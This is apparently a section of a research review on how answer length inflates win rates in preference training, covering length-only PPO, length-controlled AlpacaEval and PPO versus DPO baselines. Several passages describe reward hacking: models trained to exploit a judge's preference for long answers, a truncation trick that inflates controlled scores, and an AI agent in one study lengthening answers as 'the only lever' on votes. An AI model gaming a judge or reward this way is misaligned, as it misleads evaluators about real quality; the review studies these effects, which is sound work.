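The researchers next tried to stop PPO from lengthening its answers, with standard PPO as the baseline. Some of the changes affected the PPO step:

- Reward scaling subtracts a running average from each reward and divides by a running standard deviation.
- Omission drops answers from the training batch if they exceed the SFT model's average length by more than 24 tokens.
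- A length penalty lowers the reward as the answer grows.

Other interventions changed the reward model's training data. Balancing removes preference pairs until the preferred answer is shorter as often as it is longer, and by the same amounts. Random pairing adds pairs in which an answer to the question asked, even a poor answer, is preferred to an answer to a different question. This trains the reward model to give higher scores to answers that are about the question.

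| Dataset | Change | Average length (tokens) | Win rate against standard PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | None (standard PPO) | 230 | 50 |
| WebGPT | Reward scaling | 128 | 49 |
| WebGPT | Omission | 127 | 48 |
| WebGPT | Random pairing | 139 | 49 |
| Stack | None (standard PPO) | 257 | 50 |
| Stack | Reward scaling | 249 | 46 |
| Stack | Random pairing | 256 | 58 |
| Stack | Balancing | 148 | 57 |
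| RLCD | None (standard PPO) | 94 | 50 |
| RLCD | Length penalty | 72 | 44 |
| RLCD | Random pairing | 112 | 44 |
| RLCD | Balancing | 82 | 44 |

On WebGPT, three changes cut output length by about 40% or more, and none lowered the win rate by more than two points. Reward scaling also lost over 40% of the rise in the reward score, yet its win rate hardly changed. This illustrates why the non-length reward gain can't substitute for a win rate.

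On Stack, the PPO model whose reward model was trained on balanced data wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the SFT model's 203. The judge still preferred them to standard PPO answers in 57% of comparisons. Random pairing did about as well on Stack with no change in length. Both results mean that a better reward model can improve the content of answers in ways the judge detects.

Neither method worked on every dataset. Both lost to standard PPO on RLCD, and the length penalty stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. The paper gives no win rate for balancing on WebGPT. With this many variants and datasets, a few good results could be luck, although a 57% score on 500 prompts is about three standard errors above 50%.

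### Three explanations for the tie

A judge that simply rewards length could explain why length-only PPO matches standard PPO, but it doesn't fit several other results. The simulated annotators in AlpacaFarm did choose longer answers more often than not, which is consistent with the two PPO models' similar win rates. But a judge that simply rewarded length should have marked down the WebGPT models whose answers were 100 tokens shorter, favored the longest of eight answers, and rejected the short answers from the balanced Stack model. On RLCD, tripling the KL penalty produced slightly longer answers than standard PPO (97 tokens against 94), yet the judge preferred them only 43% of the time.

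The longer answers might also have been better. When asked which mixture a magnet could separate, the SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO model chose iron nails and aluminium nails, which is right, though it explained the physics badly. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model credited muscle memory in one sentence. The PPO model took seven sentences and concluded that it was mostly a matter of choice and comfort. A judge could reasonably prefer the longer answer in the first case, but the longer answer in the second looks like padding.

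We would need human ratings of the same answers to choose between these two explanations, and the paper has none. Scores from AlpacaFarm's model judges aren't enough, because they had already shown a gain from PPO that human raters did not find.

A third possibility is that training for length also improved the model's answers in other ways. The main evidence is the comparison with the longest of eight samples, and Singhal and colleagues describe "qualitative" improvements beyond choosing longer samples. If they are right, length-only PPO doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the answers may also have become more thorough or better organised.

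The conclusion about the reward model holds under all three explanations. Length-only PPO used a reward that contained no information about the question or anyone's preferences, so on WebGPT and RLCD the learned reward wasn't needed to get a win rate of that size against SFT. On Stack, the direct comparison shows a benefit from the learned reward, so even in this experiment it is false that reinforcement learning taught only length.

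The experiment is also small, covering one 7-billion-parameter model, public preference data and a single goal, helpfulness. The win rates don't account for variation between training runs. The judges used models from 2023, and newer ones may respond to length differently, as Soumik's tests suggest. Singhal and colleagues note that companies with larger private datasets may not have the same problem.

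Later work sometimes drops these limits. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) presents the result under a heading that attributes most of the apparent gain in chat training to length. It adds that all the evidence comes from chat models and that researchers have not tested whether length inflates scores in models that also process images.

### Later controls with other simple rewards

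Since 2025, researchers have applied the same logic to other rewards. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward model with BLEU, an old measure from machine translation. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that an answer shares with a reference answer and penalises answers that are too short. They also trained models with random numbers as the reward, to check whether reinforcement learning raises scores whatever it rewards. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt.

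GPT-4.1-mini judged the models on four benchmarks of instruction following. The table gives the average scores:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 34.3 | 30.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 |
| SFT | 40.0 | 32.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 |

For the larger model, rewarding word overlap (BLEU) reproduced 10.3 of the 11.6 points gained with the reward model, and the random reward reproduced one point. So the gain depends on an informative reward, but that reward doesn't have to be a learned model of human preference. Unlike the length formula, BLEU contains a lot of information about content, because it compares each output with a good answer that a person or model has already written.

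Chang and colleagues also measured how well these simple rules predict human votes on Chatbot Arena. Always choosing the longer answer matched the human vote 65.1% of the time, and choosing by BLEU with five references matched it 74.2% of the time. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B. One rated the BLEU model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. Both figures count ties in the BLEU model's favour, so they are weaker evidence of equal quality than they appear.

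In mathematics, random rewards did much better, at least at first. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. If we interpreted this result the same way as the length experiment, we would conclude that correct rewards added only about eight points over random ones.

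But Llama and OLMo2 improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's own gains largely vanished on a newer set of competition problems. One explanation is that Qwen had seen the benchmark during pretraining. When given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Qwen improved steadily on these with correct rewards, but its gains with random or incorrect rewards were small and unstable, or absent.

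*Checking the Checkers* treats the cause as unsettled. Another proposed explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplifies a style of reasoning that Qwen already tends to produce. Either way, a control run on only one base model can mislead, and Singhal and colleagues used only LLaMA 7B.

Some controls don't require any training. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) examined models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics that also seemed to improve on multiple-choice questions in other subjects. Scoring programs often look for the final answer inside a special box command, so they miss correct answers that many base models give in plain text. The models learn to use the box during training.

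Lyu rescored the same answers with a program that parses both answer formats. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the pooled gain came from a change of format. In a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with a different recipe, almost none of the gain came from format. Format can account for part of the gain here, as length can in chat evaluations, and in both cases the share depends on the models and the scoring.

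### Gains that remain at equal length

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated how much of the gain length can't explain. It used human raters, so doubts about model judges don't apply. The raters preferred the model trained with human feedback to its SFT baseline 73% of the time on summaries and 64% on helpful dialogue. After a statistical adjustment to equal length, both figures were 61%. Length therefore accounted for about half of the lead over 50% on summaries and about a fifth on dialogue.

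Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern for DPO when they compared Tülu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters with reference answers of matching length. DPO still raised the win rate, but by less than in the usual comparison.

DPO models also write longer answers for a reason unrelated to the judge. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* that DPO calculates an answer's reward by summing a contribution from every token. If each token contributes 0.01, a preferred answer of 300 tokens leads a rejected answer of 100 tokens by 2 points only because it is longer. Training gives too much weight to pairs like this and too little to pairs whose preferred answer is short. A DPO model can therefore become wordier than the preference data alone would make it. Standard PPO avoids this problem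 because its reward model gives one score to the whole answer.

The choice of preference labels also affects answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on preferences chosen by GPT-4o with DPO on preferences set by a crude rule that favors the larger model's answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote answers about 200 characters longer and scored unexpectedly low on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, probably because of the correction.

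A simple check is to keep only the pairs whose answers have almost the same length. *reWordBench* (2025) did this when comparing models trained with a more robust reward model to models trained with an ordinary one. When the two answers were within three tokens of each other in length, the models trained with the more robust reward model won 58%, 57% and 52% of comparisons in three settings. Each setting had only 100 to 250 such pairs, so the margins of error are 6 to 10 points, and even the 58% may not be a real lead.

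*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) provides the clearest counterexample to the idea that gains from chat training come mostly from length. Standard GRPO doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark scored by a model judge, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the reward by length raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8 while the average length rose by only seven tokens. Extra length can't explain that 15.6-point gain, although some other change in style may have raised the judge's scores.

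*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) tests its own length-control method more carefully, adjusting the scores for length and having a second model judge the same answers. The method stayed ahead of two competing length-control methods in both checks. With scores adjusted for length, it also came close to a model trained for quality without length control.

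## Removing length from the comparison

Researchers can also leave the models and the judge as they are and adjust the win rate afterwards. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the judge would prefer if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They use a regression to estimate how much length contributed to the judge's existing choices, then recalculate the win rate without that contribution.

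The length-controlled win rate is based on the idea that a model affects the judge's choices directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length. It estimates only the direct effect.

### The regression

For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the regression predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

$$P(\text{judge prefers } m) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh(\Delta / s)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

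Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

- The model term is the part of m's advantage that stays the same on every instruction.
- In the length term, Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions. The coefficient φ sets how strongly length affects the choice. The tanh function flattens out, so the first extra sentences count for more than later ones.
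- In the instruction term, γ_x is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients set how much that difficulty affects m's chances.

To get the controlled rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average what remains over all instructions:

$$\text{controlled win rate} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x)\big]$$

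If the model and instruction terms are both zero for an instruction, the two models are equally good on it. If φ is 1 and m's answer is one standard deviation longer, the judge prefers m's answer with probability σ(tanh(1)) = σ(0.76), or 68%. Setting the length term to zero gives σ(0), or 50%, so the whole lead came from length. An answer two standard deviations longer would get 72%, and no answer of any length would get more than about 73%. With answers one standard deviation longer, a φ of only 0.42 would give a model no better than its opponent the 58% that PPO scored against SFT.

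The length term is zero when the answers are equally long and changes sign when the models swap places. The controlled rate therefore behaves like an ordinary win rate in that a model scores 50% against itself and the two models' scores add up to 100%.

Dubois and colleagues estimate γ_x once, from all the models on the leaderboard, and the other coefficients separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change the other models' scores. They therefore estimate each model's φ from how its results vary over the 805 instructions. If a model wins more often where its answer is unusually long, its φ is positive.

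That pattern doesn't prove that length caused the wins. A model may write more on subjects it knows well and win there because of that knowledge. The instruction term only partly controls for this, because it measures how hard an instruction is for the baseline. Each model also has a single φ for all instructions, so the correction treats a needed warning and a repeated sentence alike.

### Asking for brief or detailed answers

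If length control works, telling a model to be brief or thorough should not change its score much. Dubois and colleagues tested this by asking models to be as concise as possible without leaving out necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible:

| Model | Win rate (%) | Brief | Usual | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
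| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Raw | 9.4 | 15.8 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Controlled | 21.6 | 30.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | Raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Controlled | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline here, so its usual answers score exactly 50%. One sentence in the prompt changed its raw win rate by 41 points but its length-controlled win rate by only 10.

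The other models' ranges changed much less. Claude 2.1's shrank from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Dubois and colleagues measure the spread relative to the size of the win rates, and by that measure it fell from about 25% to 10%. It fell partly because controlling for length raised these models' win rates, since their answers were usually shorter than the baseline's.

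Some of the remaining variation may reflect real differences in quality. A model that answers as briefly as possible will sometimes leave out something useful, and a controlled win rate of 41.9% could fairly reflect those omissions.

Controlling for length also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places. Several open models with preference training fell. The best known, a Mistral model that Snorkel AI trained with repeated rounds of DPO, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, 19 points above that of the June 2023 GPT-4. After the length control, the win rates were 30.0% for the Snorkel model and 30.2% for GPT-4.

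Dubois and colleagues consider these falls consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024) supports this for Snorkel's own model. Both the reward model that ranked its training answers and the AlpacaEval judge favoured long answers, so training produced longer answers and a higher score. The company asked for the leaderboard to adjust for length.

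### Cutting the bad answers short

A developer could cheat a simple version of the regression by keeping only the answers that are much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cutting all the others down to a few characters. The model would then lose when its answers are very short and win when the lengths match. The regression would attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would win nearly every comparison if its answers were longer.

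When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9%. They then penalised large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length. This reduced the controlled rate for the manipulated answers to 12.2% and hardly changed it for models whose answers had not been manipulated. The fix is only partial, because 12.2% is still more than three times the raw rate.

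### Other ways to make lengths equal

The length-balanced win rate splits the prompts by which model wrote the longer answer, computes a win rate for each group and averages the two. Suppose a PPO model writes the longer answer on 450 of 500 prompts, and wins 60% of those and 40% of the other 50. Its raw win rate is 58%, and its balanced win rate is 50%. The group of 50 prompts counts for half of the balanced rate, so the margin of error is 7.2 points instead of 4.3. The method ignores how much longer an answer is, so it treats an answer that is a few words longer the same as one that is three times as long.

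The length-normalised win rate divides the raw rate by a number that grows with the average difference in length. The result is no longer a real win rate, because the two models' figures may not add up to 100%. For example, if we divide the wordier model's 70% by 1.2 and its opponent's 30% by 0.8, we get 58% and 38%.

Dubois and colleagues compared these methods on three measures. The first is the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, the second is the relative spread across the brief, usual and detailed prompts, and the third is how many points a model gains from truncating its bad answers:

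| Method | Correlation with Arena | Spread across prompts (%) | Gain from truncation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26 | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10 | 8.5 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15 | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15 | 40.8 |

The length-controlled rate does best on the first two measures, while simple division resists truncation better. Balancing is easy to exploit because a few good answers can decide the result for a whole group.

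Another approach changes the opponent's answer. In AdapAlpaca, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write five answers to every instruction, one in each length band from under 200 words to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each answer from the tested model with the GPT-4 answer in the same length band. No regression is needed because the two answers are similar in length.

This method produced the smaller DPO gains at equal length mentioned earlier:

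| Tülu 2 model | Gain from DPO, usual reference (points) | Gain from DPO, matched reference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| 13B | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| 70B | 8.3 | 7.0 |

Matching lengths removed between a sixth and a third of the gain. But the DPO models wrote longer answers than the SFT models, so they were compared with longer reference answers, and GPT-4 may write better at some lengths than at others. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a particular length can change the quality of an answer.

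*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the problem starts with instructions that don't specify a length. A request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could call for a few sentences or several pages, depending on what the user wants. The paper therefore adds a word limit to each of 802 AlpacaEval instructions. The limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, and that answer also serves as the baseline. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares any other answer with the baseline in the usual way.

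A model now loses the comparison if it exceeds the length limit, but the score then combines how well it keeps to the limit with how good its answers are. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo broke the limit on 49% of instructions and won 29% of comparisons. Llama 3 70B broke it on 10% and won 39%. Among the answers that kept to the limit, GPT-4 Turbo won about 58% and Llama about 43%. GPT-4 Turbo therefore lost mainly because it didn't count words well, which matters to a user who needs a short answer but is weak evidence about the quality of the content.

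The same paper tested the length-controlled win rate with a Llama 3 8B model trained to obey word limits. Changing only the limit moved the model's controlled rate from 23% to 29%. At the best length, it scored about as high as Mistral Medium, a much stronger commercial model. Some of the six-point difference may come from answers that were too short to be useful, since the tightest limits were a tenth of the original ones. Still, a developer could gain several points by picking the best length, without improving the model.

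### When the extra words are worth having

Length control assumes that readers want to compare the models as if their answers were equally long, which Dubois and colleagues call a simplifying assumption. If a PPO model has learned to add warnings and examples that people need, its answers will be longer, and the regression may subtract the value of these additions along with the effect of padding.

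The study in which Hu and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge concise and detailed answers suggests that this happens. People also compared those answers with references of matching length:

| Version of the answer | People, usual reference (%) | Judge, raw (%) | Judge, length-controlled (%) | People, matched reference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 |
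| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 |

Against the usual reference, the length-controlled win rate differs from the human win rate by 7 to 24 points, while the raw rate is within about 5. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable. But the human judges saw answers of different lengths and could prefer an answer for its length. The controlled rate should differ from theirs, because it estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

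The last column is a fairer standard, since people there judged answers of similar length. Compared with that column, the controlled rate is off by 6, 2 and 10 points. The largest error is for the prompt that asked for relevance and logic as well as detail. People still preferred those answers 59% of the time when lengths matched, but by the controlled rate they were level with GPT-4's usual answers. Controlling for length seems to have removed a real improvement here. The test is imperfect because AdapAlpaca adjusts the reference to the length of the new answer, while the regression does the reverse.

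A defender of length control can reply that the raw win rate remains available, and that the controlled one also shows whether the answers are good for their length. Longer answers also take people more time to read, a burden that a judge model doesn't share.

Controlling for length can also make a gain look larger. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, which shortened its answers from 3,147 to 1,756 characters. The raw win rate rose by less than 3 points, from 69.4% to 72.2%, but the length-controlled rate rose by nearly 18, from 59.4% to 77.1%. The judge gave the model less credit for shorter answers, and the control corrected for this. How much the model improved depends heavily on whether brevity was part of the aim. The paper also picked this checkpoint because later ones scored worse on the same benchmark,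 so both gains may be somewhat too high.

### When the lengths barely overlap

The regression can estimate how a model would do with answers as long as the baseline's only if some of the model's answers are about that long. Statisticians call this requirement overlap, or positivity. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check it. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, no data show how good its shorter answers would be.

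Missing overlap may explain a suspicious result in that paper, though the paper doesn't prove it. Fine-tuning made Llama 3 8B's answers 1,883 characters longer on average, and the model's controlled win rate seemed too high for its score on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark that checks responses against known answers.

The length-only study by Singhal and colleagues shows that the problem can affect the comparison between a PPO model and its SFT baseline. The lengths of SFT and standard PPO answers overlapped little on WebGPT and Stack. On WebGPT, SFT answers averaged 100 tokens and PPO answers averaged 230. Their analysis of rewards at equal length had the same weakness, so they repeated it with a stricter KL penalty, which kept the PPO answers to an average of 120 tokens.

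The regression can fail to separate length from quality when one model's answers are consistently longer. Suppose, as an invented example, that PPO's answers are longer by 130 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 40. The length feature is then tanh(2), or 0.96, for a difference of 80 tokens and tanh(5), or 1.00, for a difference of 200. The feature is almost constant, so the regression can't distinguish "PPO wins because its answers are longer" from "PPO wins because it is better". Both explanations fit a raw win rate of 58%, but the first implies a controlled rate of 50% and the second a controlled rate of 58%. The penalty on φ would tend to favour the second. The controlled rate would then still include the length effect, even though it would appear to have been corrected for it.

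Poor overlap could also push a controlled rate the other way. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers of 600 to 800 words, those answers had a raw win rate of 71% over its usual ones and a controlled rate of 54%. At 800 to 1,000 words, the raw rate was 67%, but the controlled rate fell to 36%. The answers in this longer range averaged 913 words, compared with 364 for the usual ones. They may have been that much worse than the usual answers, or the regression may have had too few answers near 364 words to make a sound prediction.

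The proposed fix is to prompt the model for shorter or longer answers until the lengths overlap. This gives the regression real data on answers of similar length, but an answer the model was told to keep short may differ from one it would otherwise write. An easier precaution is to report how many prompts have answers of similar length. If only 20 of 500 do, we can't learn much about equal-length answers from any adjustment.

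Overlap is usually less of a problem on a leaderboard, where many models write answers about as long as the baseline's. It is also less of a problem for length-only PPO on WebGPT, where its answers averaged 118 tokens, just 18 more than the SFT model's. Controlling for length might therefore leave much of the PPO model's lead in place, even though it was trained only for length.

### Checking against voters who also like long answers

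The main evidence that length control brings the judge closer to people is that the judge's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The bootstrap p-value for the difference is 0.07, so the rise is suggestive but could be due to chance.

Arena's voters may also favour longer answers. A judge with the same bias would often agree with them, so their agreement would not show that either was right. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this. They call Arena a silver standard and note that its voters may focus on surface features rather than facts.

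Their best reply is that removing length made the two rankings more alike. If the voters had rewarded length as strongly as the judge did, removing it should have made the rankings less alike. The result therefore suggests that the judge overvalued length by the voters' standard. That supports some correction for length, but it doesn't show that removing length entirely is the right one.

People can strongly prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same NVIDIA base model, and people compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

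They controlled for length much as AlpacaEval does, by adding it to a Bradley-Terry model, along with the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena's leaderboard has shown ratings with this kind of style control by default since May 2025. A new comparison between length-controlled AlpacaEval and that leaderboard would therefore check one adjusted ranking against another, both based on the assumption that style should not count.

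Style control changed which model came first. In the second round, NVIDIA's own assistant had a raw rating of 1,134, against 1,041 for the model trained by GPT-6 Astra. After style control, the ratings were 1,054 and 1,061, practically a tie. Yet in an extra round of voting among three of the leading models, people compared these two 65 times and chose NVIDIA's answers 39 times and the other model's 18 times. The raw result is the better guide for a developer who wants to know which assistant people will choose.

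One agent concluded from its feedback that length was "the only lever" on votes. Another, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, raised its model's median answer length from 61 tokens to 508. Even after style control, that model gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's assistant, more than any other model. Style control may have missed part of the length effect, or the longer answers may have been much more useful, which is plausible because many of the model's earlier answers were very short. Length can't explain every gain, since another model improved by 98 points with answers about as long as before.

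### Controlled win rates in 2025 and 2026

Length control is now routine in research on preference training. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate as its main measure and also reports the raw rate and average length. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, uses the length-controlled rate too, but with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which cut the cost by about 90%. Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with a model judge, has a built-in length adjustment. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, this adjustment lowered the new method's score on hard prompts from 20.4 to 17.3, just ahead of a rival method's 16.9.

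The meaning of a length-controlled win rate depends on the judge and the baseline. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses its own evaluation setup and warns that its rates are therefore not comparable with those on the public leaderboard or in other papers. It adds that the 0.98 correlation with Arena applies only to the original judge and reference answers. By the same reasoning, the correlation may not hold for *Olmo 3*'s scores.

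The same paper points out that AlpacaEval's standard error for length-controlled win rates is misleadingly small. For that paper's results, it is at most 0.26 points, compared with up to 1.9 for the raw win rates. The length-controlled figure measures only how well the regression fits and leaves out the uncertainty from having just 805 prompts. A reader who took it at face value might treat a one-point lead as solid when it could easily be chance.

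It is safer to control for length in more than one way. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, rechecked several AlpacaEval rankings from three judges using two methods: keeping only prompts where the answer's length was within 25% of the baseline's, and applying a logistic adjustment. All three judges still ranked Qwen3-Next-80B above the larger Qwen3-235B under both methods, so length doesn't explain that result.

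Before length control, the judges had also all ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. After length control, the winner depended on the judge and the method. In a third comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts where their answers were similar in length, but the logistic adjustment of the same judge's verdicts put Flash ahead, 86.3% to 85.4%.

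## What beating an SFT or PPO baseline shows

Many papers on preference training go from a win rate to a conclusion in one step: the judge prefers the new model to the baseline, so the new method made the model better. That step depends on six premises:

1. The judge chooses as people would.
2. People choose the better answer.
3. The baseline had a fair chance.
4. The gain came from the ingredient that the researchers credit.
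5. The judge is independent of the training signal.
6. The result holds against other baselines.

There is already evidence against two of these. AlpacaFarm's simulated judges showed a gain from PPO that people did not see, and PPO with a reward for length alone came within two points of standard PPO's win rate against SFT. The others need evidence of their own. Even a judge that always agreed with people would give a misleading result if the researchers had trained the baseline badly.

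### ChatGPT with a length limit

In AlpacaFarm's human evaluation, ChatGPT's win rate against Davinci003 was 52.9%, slightly below the PPO model's 55.1%. But ChatGPT was at a disadvantage because Dubois and colleagues had limited its answers to 1,000 characters. Longer ones would not fit in the simulated annotators' context window (the amount of text a model can read at once). In AlpacaEval, which didn't have this limit, ChatGPT's win rate was 89% and PPO's was 44%.

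The Bradley-Terry formula converts each pair of figures into a predicted head-to-head win rate. PPO should beat ChatGPT 52% of the time based on the human figures, but only 9% of the time based on the AlpacaEval figures.

The limit can't explain the whole reversal, because the judges changed too. Even with the limit, simulated annotators put ChatGPT well ahead, at 61.4% compared with 46.8% for a PPO model trained on simulated labels. ChatGPT's two simulated results give a better estimate of how much the limit lowered its score. It got 61.4% with the limit and 89% without it, a difference of about 28 points, though the two simulated judges were slightly different.

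The 2.2-point lead PPO had among human judges was also too small to show that PPO was better. Each win rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the lead has a margin of error of 4.7 points if we treat the win rates as independent.

An SFT baseline can have a similar handicap even if no one imposed it. AlpacaFarm's SFT model wrote answers averaging 278 characters, and picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised the average to 570. If judges rate longer answers higher, the baseline loses partly because its answers are short, which one sentence in the prompt might change. An easy way to test this is to ask the SFT model for detailed, relevant and logical answers, as Hu and colleagues did with other models, although a small model may not follow the prompt well. If the prompt closes most of the gap, PPO's main benefit is that users don't have to type the request.

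### Badly tuned PPO baselines

When standard PPO is the baseline, the main worry is that it was easy to beat. DPO became popular partly because the paper that introduced it showed it matching or beating PPO. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's at its best temperature.

The comparison on dialogue was weaker. The researchers tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it did better than the Pythia-2.8B base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO. DPO's success against that stand-in is weak evidence about how it would do against a working PPO model.

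*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether PPO's poor results came from its set-up. The researchers started with an ordinary version of PPO and added three changes one at a time:

- Advantage normalisation puts the training signal on a common scale. An answer's advantage is how much better it scored than expected.
- Larger batches use more than the original 64 answers for each update.
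- A moving reference changes the model that the KL penalty uses for comparison. Instead of staying fixed at the SFT model, the reference slowly follows the model in training, so PPO can move further from its starting point.

They used two kinds of task. In dialogue, a reward model that had taken no part in training scored the answers. In coding, the reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so PPO could not exploit the errors of a learned reward model. The coding columns show the share of problems solved in five attempts:

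| Model | Dialogue score | Introductory problems (%) | Interview problems (%) | Competition problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| And larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| And a moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Ordinary PPO solved fewer than half as many introductory problems as the SFT model it started from. With all three changes, PPO beat SFT at every difficulty level. A researcher who used ordinary PPO as a coding baseline could have reported a large win for almost any method, even for the SFT model with no reinforcement learning.

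On dialogue, ordinary PPO achieved 94% of the final gain in reward score. Most win rates in preference research come from tasks like this one, so bad tuning may distort them less than the coding results suggest. But the 94% figure is based on reward scores rather than win rates, and it comes from only one dialogue dataset.

When GPT-4 compared the tuned PPO model with DPO on dialogue, it chose PPO in 42% of comparisons and DPO in 30%, and rated the other 28% as ties. With each tie counted as half a win, PPO's win rate was 56%.

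The opposite worry is that DPO may not have had a fair chance here. On CodeContest, a harder set of programming problems, SFT solved 15.2%, PPO solved 22.4% and DPO solved none. The DPO model was writing meaningless code after one pass through its training data. This shows that the run failed, but it doesn't establish that the method can't work.

DPO's results also depended heavily on how the starting model and training data were prepared. On a safety dataset, 55.4% of its answers were initially safe. This rose to 71.8% when Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset, and to 95.8% when they also removed training pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe. PPO reached 99.5% without these steps, and its answers were more helpful.

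The researchers explain DPO's sensitivity with a small example. Suppose the starting model gives answers 1 and 2 half the time each and never gives answer 3. The preference data contain only one comparison, which favors answer 1 over answer 2. DPO's loss depends on how likely answer 1 is relative to answer 2, so it is as low as possible whenever the model never gives answer 2. A model could meet this condition by giving answer 1 in 10% of cases and answer 3 in the other 90%, although nobody has judged answer 3. PPO's KL penalty rules this out because it becomes infinite if the model gives an answer that the starting model never gives.

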